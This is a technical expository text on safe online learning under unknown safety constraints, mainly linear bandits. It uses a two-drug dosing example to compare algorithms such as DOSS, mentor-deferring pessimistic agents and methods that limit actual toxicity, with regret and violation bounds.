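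Bastani and Bayati prove that greedy play achieves the optimal rate with two actions when the patients' features satisfy a condition called covariate diversity. *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits* (2025) gives that rate as log T. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) lets an adversary choose the features, then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each one. The noise makes the average regret vanish, with a bound that grows only polynomially in 1/σ. Under similar conditions, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that the regret of greedy play, averaged over a prior, nearly matches the best that any algorithm can achieve.

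In the bidding experiments of *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (2024), the greedy algorithm did well on diverse data, but on data without that diversity it had linear regret and did about as badly as never bidding. Because it may not be clear in advance whether the data will be diverse enough, Bastani and Bayati's Greedy-First algorithm starts greedily and uses the observed features and rewards to determine whether it needs to explore.

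Greedy play also succeeds on some problems because they are easy. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies problems in which repeatedly playing a bad action is enough to reveal that it is bad, and any reasonable algorithm succeeds on these. The two-drug problem is not one of them, because knowing drug one's benefit exactly gives no information about drug two's.

The running example has no such variety. Even if the patients varied, an unknown toxicity limit would still be an obstacle, because the *certified* doses would have to vary enough to explore every direction.

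### A mentor in place of exploration

A pessimistic learner can also get the data it lacks from a mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust.

Their setting is far more general than a linear bandit. Any action may change everything that happens afterwards, and the agent starts with a countable list of possible world-models, each with a prior probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities and keeps the most probable models until they cover a chosen share c of the total, such as 95 per cent. These models play the part of the confidence set. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected future reward under the *worst* of them, and calls on the mentor as follows:

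1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its current beliefs.
2. It computes how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true.
3. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

The first step is posterior sampling, but here the draw only determines who acts. The agent never tries an unfamiliar action just because a draw made it look good.

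In the two-drug example with both full doses known to be safe, suppose a mentor sometimes gives drug two, whose true benefit is 0.75. If the readings are noise-free, drug two's lower value overtakes drug one's after 20 to 53 of the mentor's patients, depending on how far drug one's lower value has risen. The learner then switches to drug two without having taken a risk itself. If the mentor never gives drug two, the learner may never discover that drug two is better.

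The general guarantee has the same limitation. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the first.

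Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and consider a world-model that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has not happened, no observation can count against this model relative to the truth. If c is high enough, the model stays in the plausible set, so any action that would cause E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then either chooses something else or defers. With probability at least

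1 − (1 − c)/w_E,

where w_E is the prior probability of that pessimistic model, the agent never causes E for the first time on its own. If w_E is 0.01, a share c of 0.9999 gives a probability of at least 99 per cent.

The designers do not have to describe E, or even think of it. This is an advantage over the certified set, which protects only against a risk that the physician has named and can measure. But the method is intractable except for very simple classes of models, and the true environment must be on the agent's list. E must also be simple enough for one of the models on the list to detect it. The performance results do not show how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor, and nothing stops the mentor from causing a disaster.

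Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask how often a learner must ask its mentor for help when some mistakes are irreparable. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances over all rounds. This is far more demanding than low average regret, because a learner that runs a 0.1 per cent risk in each round has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the *total* regret to go to zero as T grows.

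Plaut and colleagues prove that in general a learner must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online problems, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero as T grows.

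## Playing actions that are only plausibly safe

Asking a mentor for help makes sense when one mistake can be fatal, but many limits are less strict. Chen and colleagues argue that a learner facing such a limit should be optimistic about safety as well as reward, playing actions that might be safe and finding out from the readings whether they are. This replaces *hard* safety, where with high probability no round exceeds the limit, with *soft* safety, where the sum of the excesses only has to grow more slowly than T.

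### When a small excess is tolerable

A learner that accepts soft safety can start without a known safe action, whereas rules that play only certified actions need one, usually with some slack. Gangrade and colleagues point out that the literature on these rules does not account for the effort of finding it. Giving no treatment does not always provide the slack. Suppose drug one has a side effect that drug two suppresses, so that the limit is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. The zero dose meets this limit with no slack. A learner that knows nothing else about the weights cannot certify any other dose, and it learns nothing about them by giving zero.

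Harm also does not rise sharply at many limits. A liver score just beyond the level experts chose affects a patient practically the same way as a score just within it, and engineers often build wide safety margins into components. Chen and colleagues add that even permitted doses cause some bad reactions, and that a slightly higher dose causes only a few more.

One objection to soft safety is that some violations cannot be undone. If an overdose destroys a patient's liver, dosing later patients carefully does not repair it. Soft safety also gives the first patients very little protection, because almost every dose is plausibly safe when there are no data. But the learner chooses only from the action set X, so a physician can leave out doses already known to be lethal. The argument for soft safety is therefore strongest when harm rises gradually past the limit and the physician knows an outer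 bound that rules out disaster.

### Losses and excesses that cannot cancel

Write (z)₊ for z when z is positive and for zero otherwise. Gangrade and colleagues judge a learner by two sums over the T rounds:

Eff_T = Σ (θᵀ(x* − x_t))₊ and Viol_T = Σ (aᵀx_t − b)₊.

Eff_T is the *efficacy regret* and Viol_T is the *total violation*. With several limits, Viol_T adds up the largest excess from each round. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025), which studies bandits with finitely many actions, instead totals the excesses for each limit separately and uses the largest total.

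The positive parts prevent errors on different patients from canceling out. Suppose a full dose of a drug has benefit 1 and toxicity 1, and the toxicity limit is 0.5, so the best safe action is half a dose. A learner that alternates between a full dose and a placebo matches the half dose's benefit and toxicity on average, so with ordinary sums its regret and violation are both zero. But half of the patients get a toxicity 0.5 above the limit, and the other half lose a benefit of 0.5. With positive parts, Viol_T and Eff_T are therefore both 2,500 after 10,000 patients. The learner can keep both sums small only by giving most patients a dose that is nearly safe and nearly optimal.

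### DOSS

Gangrade and colleagues call their algorithm DOSS, for "doubly-optimistic safe selection" (DOSLB in the 2022 version of the paper). In each round, DOSS plays the action that maximises θ̂_tᵀx + w_t(x) over the plausibly safe set. ROFUL uses this action only to choose a direction, whereas DOSS plays it at full scale.

In the two-drug example, DOSS gives the next patient a full dose of drug two. If the true toxicities are (0.5, 0.2), the patient's expected toxicity is 0.2, which is within the limit of 0.5. But toxicities of (0.5, 0.8) are also consistent with the data, and in that case the expected toxicity is 0.8, which exceeds the limit.

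The true benefits are again (0.6, 0.75), β is still 1, and further readings are assumed to be noise-free. In the mild case, a full dose of drug two is the best safe action, so DOSS makes no mistakes. In the toxic case, the best safe action is a full dose of drug one. DOSS gives 15 patients a full dose of drug two before it starts to lower the dose, and it first tries drug one after about 50 patients. Over 10,000 patients, about 150 get too much of drug two, and the total violation is about 21.

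A short argument bounds both sums. The best safe action x* is always plausibly safe, so DOSS could have chosen it, and the proof for a known safe set gives

θᵀ(x* − x_t) ≤ 2w_t(x_t).

For safety, x_t passed the plausibility test, so its estimated toxicity is at most b + w_t(x_t). The true toxicity is at most one width above the estimate. Hence

aᵀx_t − b ≤ 2w_t(x_t).

Both right-hand sides contain the width of the action that DOSS *plays*, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds Eff_T and Viol_T by order d√T log T. Neither bound has b in the denominator, because DOSS never has to scale an action down.

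### Why no learner can avoid √T on both counts

When the safe actions form a known polytope, the optimistic rule has regret of order log²T if the best corner is clearly better than the others. Gangrade and colleagues prove that when the limit is unknown, no algorithm can always achieve logarithmic rates for both efficacy regret and violation, even with only one drug.

Let the dose x range from 0 to 1, let the benefit be x itself, and let the constraint be ax ≤ 1/4. The weight a is either (1 + κ)/2, the toxic world, or (1 − κ)/2, the mild world, with κ below 1/4. The learner may know everything except which world it is in. The best safe doses are

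1/(2(1 + κ)) in the toxic world and 1/(2(1 − κ)) in the mild world.

With κ = 0.01 these are about 0.495 and 0.505. Their midpoint is m = 1/(2(1 − κ²)), and every dose is bad in one of the two worlds:

- In the toxic world, a dose of m or more exceeds the limit by at least κ/4.
- In the mild world, a dose below m loses at least κ/2 of benefit.

The learner therefore has to tell the worlds apart, but their expected toxicity readings differ by only κx, which is at most κ. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well data can distinguish two hypotheses, is at most κ²/2 per reading and Tκ²/2 in total, however the learner chooses its doses. If κ = 1/√T, the total is at most 1/2 for every T above 16.

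Now let A be the event that at least half of the doses are m or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a standard bound on errors in telling two hypotheses apart, gives

P(A in the toxic world) + P(not A in the mild world) ≥ ½e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.30,

so at least one of these probabilities is 0.15 or more. If A happens in the toxic world, the total violation is at least (T/2)(κ/4) = √T/8. If A fails in the mild world, the efficacy regret is at least (T/2)(κ/2) = √T/4. In one of the two worlds, the expected violation or the expected efficacy regret is therefore at least 0.15 × √T/8, or about √T/53.

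For ten thousand patients this is only 1.9, so the result matters for the rate rather than the amount. It is surprising because the problem looks easy. The only corners besides the best dose are 0 and 1. Whatever T is, a dose of 0 loses at least 0.4 of benefit, and a dose of 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. The earlier lower bound for known safe sets needed a reward gap that shrinks like 1/√T. Here the wrong corners are easy to rule out, but the right one is hard to locate because T noisy readings cannot fix its position more precisely than about 1/√T.

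The theorem allows one of the two sums to be small. A learner that plays only certified actions has zero violation but regret of order √T. DOSS instead keeps regret small by accepting violation of order √T.

### Sets of constraints and their gaps

The log²T proof for a known polytope relies on a fixed list of corners, but if a limit is unknown, each corner that touches it could lie anywhere in a continuous range. Gangrade and colleagues avoid this problem by considering which constraints meet at a corner instead of where they meet. In d dimensions, a corner is a point where d constraints hold with equality. There are finitely many ways to choose d constraints, even if the exact positions of some are unknown. Each such choice is a *constraint set*.

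Each plausible value of a defines a polytope of actions that would be safe if that value were correct, and the plausibly safe set is the union of these polytopes. The optimistic score is convex, so the action DOSS plays is a corner of every such polytope that contains it. At each such corner, d constraints hold with equality under the corresponding value of a. In the paper's terms, every play *activates* at least one set of d constraints.

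Gangrade and colleagues illustrate this with the problem

maximise x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1/2, x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.

The learner does not know the first constraint or the reward weights, but it knows the other three constraints. The best safe action is x* = (1, 1/2), with a reward of 2. The four constraints form six pairs, and only one pair meets at x*.

Let ρ = 2w_t(x_t) be the uncertainty about the action that DOSS plays. Two facts restrict when DOSS can activate a wrong pair. First, the action can exceed the unknown limit by at most ρ, and if that limit is in the pair, the action is within ρ of it on either side. Second, the action's true reward is at least 2 − ρ, by the optimism argument.

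The pair of constraints x₂ = 1/2 and x₁ = x₂ meets at (1/2, 1/2), where the reward is 1.5. Because DOSS does not know the first constraint exactly, it may play (1/2 + s, 1/2 + s) with s up to ρ, which raises the reward to at most 1.5 + 3ρ. DOSS can activate this pair only if 1.5 + 3ρ is at least 2 − ρ, which requires an uncertainty ρ of at least 1/8. This threshold is the pair's *efficacy gap*.

The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = 1 meet at (1, 1), which has a reward of 3 but exceeds the limit by 1/2. DOSS can play this point only if ρ ≥ 1/2, and 1/2 is the pair's *feasibility gap*.

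In general, the feasibility gap ζ is the smallest uncertainty at which any action could activate the constraint set. Let γ be the amount by which the best such action at uncertainty ζ falls short of the reward of x*, and let s now be the most that this best reward can rise per unit of further uncertainty. The reward of the played action is then at most θᵀx* − γ + s(ρ − ζ) and at least θᵀx* − ρ. Solving for ρ gives the efficacy gap,

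η = (γ + sζ)/(1 + s).

For the five wrong pairs, the gaps are as follows.

| Constraints with equality | Where they meet | Feasibility gap | Efficacy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1/2, x₁ = x₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1/8 |
| x₂ = 1/2, x₂ = 0 | nowhere | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁ = x₂, x₁ = 1 | (1, 1) | 1/2 | −1 |
| x₁ = x₂, x₂ = 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The efficacy gap is −1 because (1, 1) has a higher reward than x*, so only its toxicity can rule it out. Each wrong pair is assigned the larger of its two gaps, and the smallest of these values is the gap Γ of the whole problem. Here Γ is 1/8.

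### From gaps to log²T

Whenever DOSS activates a wrong constraint set, ρ is at least Γ. The gap argument for a known polytope then applies with Γ in place of the reward gap, so the total loss from wrong constraint sets is of order d² log²T/Γ.

In the remaining rounds, DOSS activates only the right constraint set and loses no reward. In the example, these plays lie on the line x₁ = 1. Every action on this line from (1, 0) to (1, 1/2) is truly safe, so DOSS could have chosen any of them. The optimistic score curves upward along the line, so its highest value cannot lie strictly between those two ends. The end (1, 0) belongs to a wrong pair, which leaves x₂ ≥ 1/2. DOSS therefore plays x* or a point beyond it on the line, and earns at least as much as x*.

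The general proof assumes that any d constraints that hold with equality at x* determine it uniquely. Two identical constraints that hold with equality at x* would break this assumption. Gangrade and colleagues believe the assumption is an artefact of their proof. Under this assumption, DOSS has efficacy regret of order d² log²T/Γ, and its violation is still of order d√T log T. They also prove that some dependence on 1/Γ is unavoidable for any algorithm that keeps both sums well below T on every problem.

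### How harm depends on the size of an excess

The same argument shows that DOSS exceeds an unknown limit in nearly every round if that limit constrains the best action. The excesses shrink but continue, so how much harm DOSS does depends on how harmful a small excess is.

Suppose an excess of z does harm z^h. Gangrade and colleagues show that the total harm is of order log²T when h is 2 or more and, ignoring logarithmic factors, of order T^(1−h/2) when h is between 0 and 2. If harm grows with the square of the excess, DOSS therefore does very little harm. With h = 1/2, where even a small excess does noticeable harm, the total is of order T^(3/4). As h approaches zero, every excess counts almost equally and the total approaches order T. A limit beyond which damage is sudden and permanent is close to this last case, so the result quantifies the objection about irreversible harm.

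The total violation is much smaller if only excesses above some tolerance ε count. DOSS can incur such an excess only when ρ > ε, and the total falls to order d² log²T/ε. DOSS does not need to know ε, and the bound holds for every ε at once. A physician could set ε to a small fraction of the dose limit and still know that overdoses exceeding the limit by more than ε will become rare.

Violation is also of order log²T when the learner chooses from a finite list of actions, because it only has to decide which of them are safe and can do this without locating the limit exactly. The same rate holds when the unknown weights can take only finitely many values, provided the learner uses this knowledge in its plausibly safe set. For example, each weight might record whether a compound binds to a receptor.

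Chen and colleagues ask whether a learner could begin with DOSS to gain information quickly and then switch to cautious play. This might stop the violation from growing but could not reduce it, since Viol_T never falls.

### DOSS in simulation

Like ROFUL, DOSS is hard to compute because it searches the plausibly safe set. Even with the polytope relaxation, it solves (2d)^(U+1) convex problems per round, where U is the number of unknown limits. That is 16 problems with two drugs and one limit, and almost 13 million with 30 drugs and three limits. R-COLTS, the sampling method of Gangrade and Saligrama, offers similar guarantees with far less computation, but its bounds have an extra factor of √d.

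Gangrade and colleagues ran the relaxed DOSS on the example with x* = (1, 1/2) for 30 runs of 10,000 rounds each, with noise variance 0.1. The efficacy regret was essentially zero in most runs and reached about 100 in a few. In most runs, the algorithm activated a wrong constraint set in at most 100 of the 10,000 rounds. The total violation was about 800, and violations larger than 0.05 had almost stopped by round 5,000.

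A total excess of 800 averages 0.08 per round, or 16 per cent of the limit of 0.5. Many physicians would not consider that small. But the excess per round shrinks over time. If the total grows like √T, the excess per round is about 0.057 at round 5,000 and 0.04 at round 10,000, which fits the finding about violations above 0.05.

On the same problem, Safe-LTS started from the known safe action (0, 0) and had essentially no violation, but its average regret was over 7,000. (The paper's main text gives 3,000, but that seems to be the total slack that Safe-LTS left unused.) Since x* earns 2 per round, Safe-LTS lost more than a third of the available reward.

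Gangrade and colleagues conclude that DOSS approaches the true limit from outside much faster than Safe-LTS approaches it from inside. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only one two-dimensional problem and one cautious algorithm. It also sets 800 units of risk against 7,000 units of reward, and deciding how much reward justifies a unit of risk requires knowing how harmful an overdose is.

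## What hard safety costs and what it assumes

A learner under a hard limit approaches that limit from inside and gives up reward until it gets there. How much it gives up depends largely on the *margin* m = b − c_0, the slack at the safe action x_0 where the learner starts.

### Why a small margin is expensive

The earlier argument for scaling down x* also applies here, with m in place of b. If the learner knows the toxicity of x_0, it can certify an action a fraction γ = m/(m + 2w) of the way from x_0 to x*, where w is the width that remains for x*.

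With w = 0.5, a margin of 0.5 lets the learner go a third of the way to x*, and a margin of 0.05 lets it go less than 5 per cent of the way. The smaller margin also makes readings less informative, because the information about the new part of the treatment grows with the square of γ. The learner therefore needs about 49 times as many patients at first to learn the same amount. This is why the regret bounds contain the factor 1/m, or 1/b when x_0 is the zero dose.

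Pacchiano and colleagues prove that part of this added regret is unavoidable. For K unrelated treatments, even under their milder limit on average toxicity, no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(KT) and 1/m². The √(KT) term comes from ordinary bandits, and the 1/m² term comes from comparing two possible worlds, shown here with the benefits rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and an idle fourth treatment left out.

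| Treatment | Benefit | Toxicity in world 1 | Toxicity in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (known to be safe) | 0.125 | b − m | b − m |
| B | 1 | b + 2m | b + 2m |
| C | 0.5 | b + 2m | b − m |

In world 1, the best safe policy gives A to two thirds of patients and B to one third, for an average benefit of 0.417. Each patient given C means one fewer can be given B, which loses 0.5 in benefit. In world 2, C is safe, and replacing A with C in that policy raises the average benefit to 0.667. A learner that avoids C in world 2 therefore loses at least 0.25 per patient.

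The learner therefore has to try C often enough to find out which world it is in. The two expected toxicities of C differ by 3m, so with noise of standard deviation 1 this takes at least about 1/(9m²) readings. In world 1 those readings cost about 1/(18m²) in regret. (The published constant is 1/6 instead of 1/18, but the proof uses benefits of up to 4, although the model caps them at 1, and it understates how much each reading reveals. The order 1/m² survives both corrections.)

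This leaves a gap, because the upper bound is a product, √(KT)/m, and the lower bound is only a maximum. With four treatments, a million patients and m = 0.05, the upper bound is of order 40,000 and the lower bound is about 64. A small margin might then cause a one-off loss that stops mattering in a long trial.

Under hard safety it is not, as a variant of the earlier toxic and mild worlds shows. Suppose a standard treatment has toxicity b − m, and a dose s of an additional drug raises the benefit by vs. The drug also raises the toxicity by (2m + κ)s in the toxic world and (2m − κ)s in the mild one, with κ = 1/(4√T) and κ < m. The highest safe dose is m/(2m + κ) in the toxic world, just below one half, and m/(2m − κ) in the mild one, just above one half. If the noise has standard deviation 1, T readings barely distinguish the worlds, because by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any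 event differs between them by at most 0.25.

A learner that is safe with probability 0.95 must keep every dose at or below the lower limit in the toxic world, so it also does this in the mild world with probability at least 0.7. When it does, it loses at least vκ/(2m) per patient in the mild world, or v√T/(8m) in total. With v = 0.5 and T = 10,000 patients, the total loss is at least 62.5 for a margin of m = 0.1 and 625 for m = 0.01.

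This caution prevents little excess toxicity. If the learner gave every patient the higher of the two doses, it would exceed the limit in the toxic world by about κ per patient, for a total of about 25 with the larger margin and 29 with the smaller one. DOSS allows violations of this kind, and its regret bound does not contain the margin.

If the margin m is unknown, the learner must also estimate it. Pacchiano and colleagues have the learner play x_0 until it has estimated m to within a factor of two. This adds regret of order log T times the larger of (1 − r_0)/m² and 1/(1 − r_0), where r_0 is the expected reward of x_0.

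### What the physician has to supply

A safety certificate is only as reliable as the information behind it. Every certificate requires a known limit b and a fixed toxicity vector a. The other requirements depend on the test.

| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | Linear toxicity, the noise scale R and a bound on the length of a |
| Length at most b/S_a | Linear toxicity and a bound S_a on the length of a |
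| Known safe action x_0 | Positive slack at x_0, and either its toxicity or time to measure it |
| Limit on actual toxicity | The noise scale, a bound on the toxicity weights and, in Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, the dose-response curve |

The noise scale is the easiest of these to check. A physician who gives several patients the same dose can see how much their readings vary. If readings must lie in a known range, half the length of that range is a valid R. Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that a learner can also use an upper confidence estimate. The physician needs the bound S_a, however, before taking any readings.

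If S_a is too low, the length test can allow an unsafe action. In an earlier example with two drugs, the limit was 0.5, S_a was 1 and a full dose of drug two had a toxicity of 0.8. If that toxicity is really 1.6, the test still allows a first dose of 0.5, whose expected toxicity of 0.8 exceeds the limit by 0.3.

The ellipsoid test also fails, because its radius contains the same mistaken bound. With R = 0.1, it certifies a first dose of 0.39 as safe, although the expected toxicity at that dose is 0.63. The stated 95 per cent confidence does not help, because giving that dose is certain to be an overdose.

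If the readings are noise-free, three patients at a dose of 0.5 are enough to bring the true a back inside the ellipsoid, so the ellipsoid test recovers. The length test never changes, and ROFUL, the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues, accepts any action that passes either test. If drug two is the better drug, about 36 patients get a dose of 0.5 before the largest plausibly safe dose falls below that level. From then on, the length test lets ROFUL give the largest plausibly safe dose at full scale, just as DOSS would. The learner keeps exceeding the limit by shrinking amounts, although its designer expected hard safety.

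With S_a = 2, the first dose would have been 0.25 and its toxicity 0.4. Setting the bound too high slows learning, but that is usually better than setting it too low.

### When toxicity is not linear

Linearity lets the learner predict the effect of a dose it has never given. Without a link like this between actions, hard safety is impossible for a list of untested treatments. Pacchiano and colleagues note that giving the safe treatment provides no information about the others, so the first trial of any of them may break the limit.

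The link can also make an unsafe dose look safe. Suppose the true toxicity of a dose s is 0.8s², which rises slowly at first and then more steeply. A physician who gives half doses sees an average toxicity of 0.2, so the linear estimate for a full dose is 0.4. With R = 0.1, about 800 such readings are enough to certify the full dose under a limit of 0.5, even though its true toxicity is 0.8.

A learner can protect itself if it knows how wrong the linear model can be. Suppose the toxicity of every action is within ε of aᵀx for some vector a. Each past reading then carries an extra error e_s of size at most ε, and together these errors shift the estimate by V_t⁻¹Σ e_s x_s. In the norm that defines the ellipsoid, the length of this shift is at most

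√(Σ e_s²) ≤ ε√t.

The safety guarantee therefore still holds if the learner adds ε√t to the radius β_t and ε to the predicted toxicity of each action.

The drawback is an allowance that never disappears. For a dose given in every round, the two additions approach a total of 2ε. If the limit binds, the learner stays at least about 2ε below it forever, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. In the example, the best straight line through zero misses the true curve by up to 0.137. With an allowance based on that error, the learner cannot certify even the half dose as safe, although it has already given that dose to 800 patients and their average toxicity was only 0.2.

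Fitting a better curve avoids this loss. If the physician knows that toxicity rises with the square of the dose, the learner can replace s with s², which makes the model linear again. Dragazis and Pacchiano's known dose-response curve serves the same purpose.

### When the constraint changes

Hutchinson and colleagues point out that their result for ROFUL still holds when the limit b and the action set X vary from round to round, because the proof compares each action with the best safe action of the same round and the readings still depend on the same a. A physician can therefore set a lower limit for a frail patient.

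A change in a itself is more dangerous, because the estimate averages old and new readings. Suppose a full dose of drug two has a toxicity of 0.4 for the first 1,000 patients, all of whom receive it, and 0.6 afterwards, perhaps because of a change in manufacturing. With a limit of 0.5, R = 0.1 and otherwise noise-free readings, the learner certifies the full dose for about 450 more patients before lowering it. If the change comes after 10,000 patients, about 8,000 more receive the full dose, because the longer record makes the learner more confident and its average slower to change.

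The inequality for misspecified models applies here too, where e_s is the difference between an old action's toxicity when it was taken and its toxicity now. If the physician can bound the drift, the learner can widen its ellipsoid accordingly. The learner can also discard old readings, which shortens the delay but leaves less data and so lowers the certified doses. OSOCO covers constraints that vary at random rather than drift.

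### Expected toxicity and actual toxicity

Even when every input is correct, a limit on expected toxicity allows many patients to exceed it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability that a patient's actual toxicity exceeds b is

Φ((aᵀx − b)/σ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. At the limit this is Φ(0) = 1/2, whatever σ is. When the limit binds, x* lies exactly on it, so a learner that approaches x* also approaches a 50 per cent rate of actual violations. To bring the rate down to 5 per cent, the expected toxicity must be 1.64 standard deviations below the limit.

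Chen and colleagues argue for soft safety partly because, when σ = 0.1, an expected toxicity 0.01 above the limit raises the share of patients over the limit only from 50 to 54 per cent. One can equally conclude that expected toxicity is the wrong quantity to limit.

Dragazis and Pacchiano take the second view in their August 2026 paper. A dose s produces a toxicity of g(s)(q + ξ), where g is the known dose-response curve, q is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose and ξ is noise of scale R. The value of q is a linear function of the patient's features with unknown weights. The probability that ξ exceeds R√(2 log(1/δ)) is at most δ, so the actual toxicity stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ if

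g(s)(q + R√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ b.

For a patient with q = 0.5, a limit on expected toxicity of 0.5 permits the full dose. With R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on actual toxicity permits only g(s) = 0.67. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, only 0.7 per cent of such patients exceed the limit, so the test is stricter than necessary. It is stricter because it must work for every noise distribution of that scale. A physician who knew that the noise was Gaussian could allow g(s) = 0.75.

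The guarantee holds for each patient separately, so δ = 0.05 still allows up to 500 violations among 10,000 patients. To have a 95 per cent chance of no violations, the physician can set δ to 0.05/10,000. This lowers g(s) only to 0.50, because the margin grows slowly as δ shrinks.

Because q is unknown, the learner uses the highest plausible value in the safety test and an optimistic estimate of the benefit. The regret is of order (1 + SL/b)·d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where S bounds the lengths of the two weight vectors and L bounds the length of a patient's feature vector. Regret is measured against a physician who knows all the weights but must obey the same limit on actual toxicity, so it excludes the benefit that everyone loses by obeying the stricter limit. In the example, that loss is a third of the response to a full dose.

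The model also makes safe exploration easier than in other settings. Since g is known, the learner can divide each reading by g(s), which leaves q plus noise of the same scale for every positive dose. A tiny dose is therefore as informative as a full one. This noise assumption is plausible when the variation comes from how strongly a patient responds. If the variation comes from the laboratory instrument, the noise does not shrink with the dose, and the learner gains almost no information from a tiny dose.

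In simulations with ten different limits, their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02 per cent of rounds. A baseline that restricted only expected toxicity exceeded it in 13 to 24 per cent of rounds. The baseline's rate is well below one half, probably because the randomly drawn benefit was negative for about half of the patients, who should receive no dose.

### Why nobody can identify the best safe policy exactly

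A physician may care more about the recommendation at the end of a trial than about regret during it. In *pure exploration*, the learner collects readings until it can recommend a policy with a chosen level of confidence. Here, a policy is the share of patients who get each treatment. Das, Azize and Basu prove in *Safely Optimal* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that exactly identifying the best safe policy under unknown linear constraints is statistically unstable.

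An example from Das and Basu (2024), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, shows how this happens. Three treatments have benefits of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and their shares π₁, π₂ and π₃ must satisfy

0·π₁ − 0.3π₂ − 0.2π₃ ≤ 0.

The best policy gives everyone treatment one and meets the constraint with no slack. A second constraint has slack and does not matter here. If the first coefficient changes from 0 to 0.005, giving everyone treatment one is no longer safe, and the best policy gives treatment two to 1.6 per cent of patients.

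To tell which of these policies is right, the learner must detect a difference of 0.005 through noise of standard deviation 1. That takes on the order of 1/0.005² = 40,000 readings, the same order of magnitude that Das and Basu report. A difference of 0.0005 would take four million. Because the true coefficient can be arbitrarily close to zero, no finite number of readings is enough in every case. If the constraints were known, the candidate policies would be at known corners with a fixed gap in benefit between them, so the learner could identify the best one.

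The policy that includes treatment two is safe in both cases, and in the first case its benefit is only 0.003 below the maximum. A physician who accepts any safe policy within 0.01 of the best can recommend this one without knowing which coefficient is correct. The goal in both papers is therefore a safe policy that is optimal up to a chosen tolerance.

Das and Basu's algorithm LAGEX uses the plausibly safe set while it collects data and stops only when its estimates of both benefits and constraints are accurate enough. Das and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of readings for separate treatments and for linear bandits. Their algorithm PRUNE matches these bounds asymptotically.

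Exact identification is more realistic for a fixed list of actions that the learner cannot mix. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) studies such lists in linear bandits. If an action is 0.1 away from the safety limit, the learner needs on the order of 100 direct readings to decide whether the action is safe, but at a distance of 0.001 it needs on the order of a million. The paper therefore also compares each action with the best one that is at least ε inside the limit, which removes borderline actions from the comparison.

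Identification methods do not protect patients the way a certified set does. Chen and colleagues note that these methods do not enforce safety during learning, and that those that find good actions quickly can guarantee safety only up to a given precision. A physician who needs both a safe trial and a precise recommendation must accept slower learning.

### How far the tests go beyond simulation

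Most of the experiments use simulated problems. Amani, Moradipari, Gangrade and their colleagues tested their algorithms on rewards and risks that were linear, so their tests can show whether an algorithm is slow or overly cautious, but not what happens when the linear model is wrong. Hutchinson and colleagues' electricity network was more realistic, but it was also simulated.

Dragazis and Pacchiano use NASA's records of ageing lithium-ion batteries, treating the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the benefit and the temperature as the toxicity. A language model turns the five preceding time steps into a list of 2,048 numbers, which serves as the "patient's" features.

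The test uses real battery records but generates its outcomes from a linear model, because each record includes the temperature only for the current the battery received, not for others the learner might choose. Dragazis and Pacchiano fit linear weights to about 100,000 records, treat those weights as the true ones and run the algorithm on the remaining records. This keeps the features realistic, but it also guarantees that the linear model is correct, and the learner's choices could not overheat a real battery.

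The theorem's regret bound is also too loose to be useful at this problem size. With 2,048 features and 100,000 rounds, d√T is about 650,000 before constants and logarithms, more than six times the number of rounds. Low regret in this experiment would be encouraging, but it would not follow from the theorem.

Das and Basu also report that LAGEX needed the fewest samples of the algorithms they compared in experiments on synthetic and real data. Those experiments test how quickly a learner can recommend a policy, so they provide little evidence about whether it can keep every action safe while learning.

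Dragazis and Pacchiano leave a thorough study of drug dosing to future work because large medical datasets with detailed patient information are hard to obtain. Even those datasets would show each patient's response to only one dose. Testing the safety guarantee directly requires a system that responds to the learner's own choices, such as a battery on a test bench with an independent temperature cut-off.
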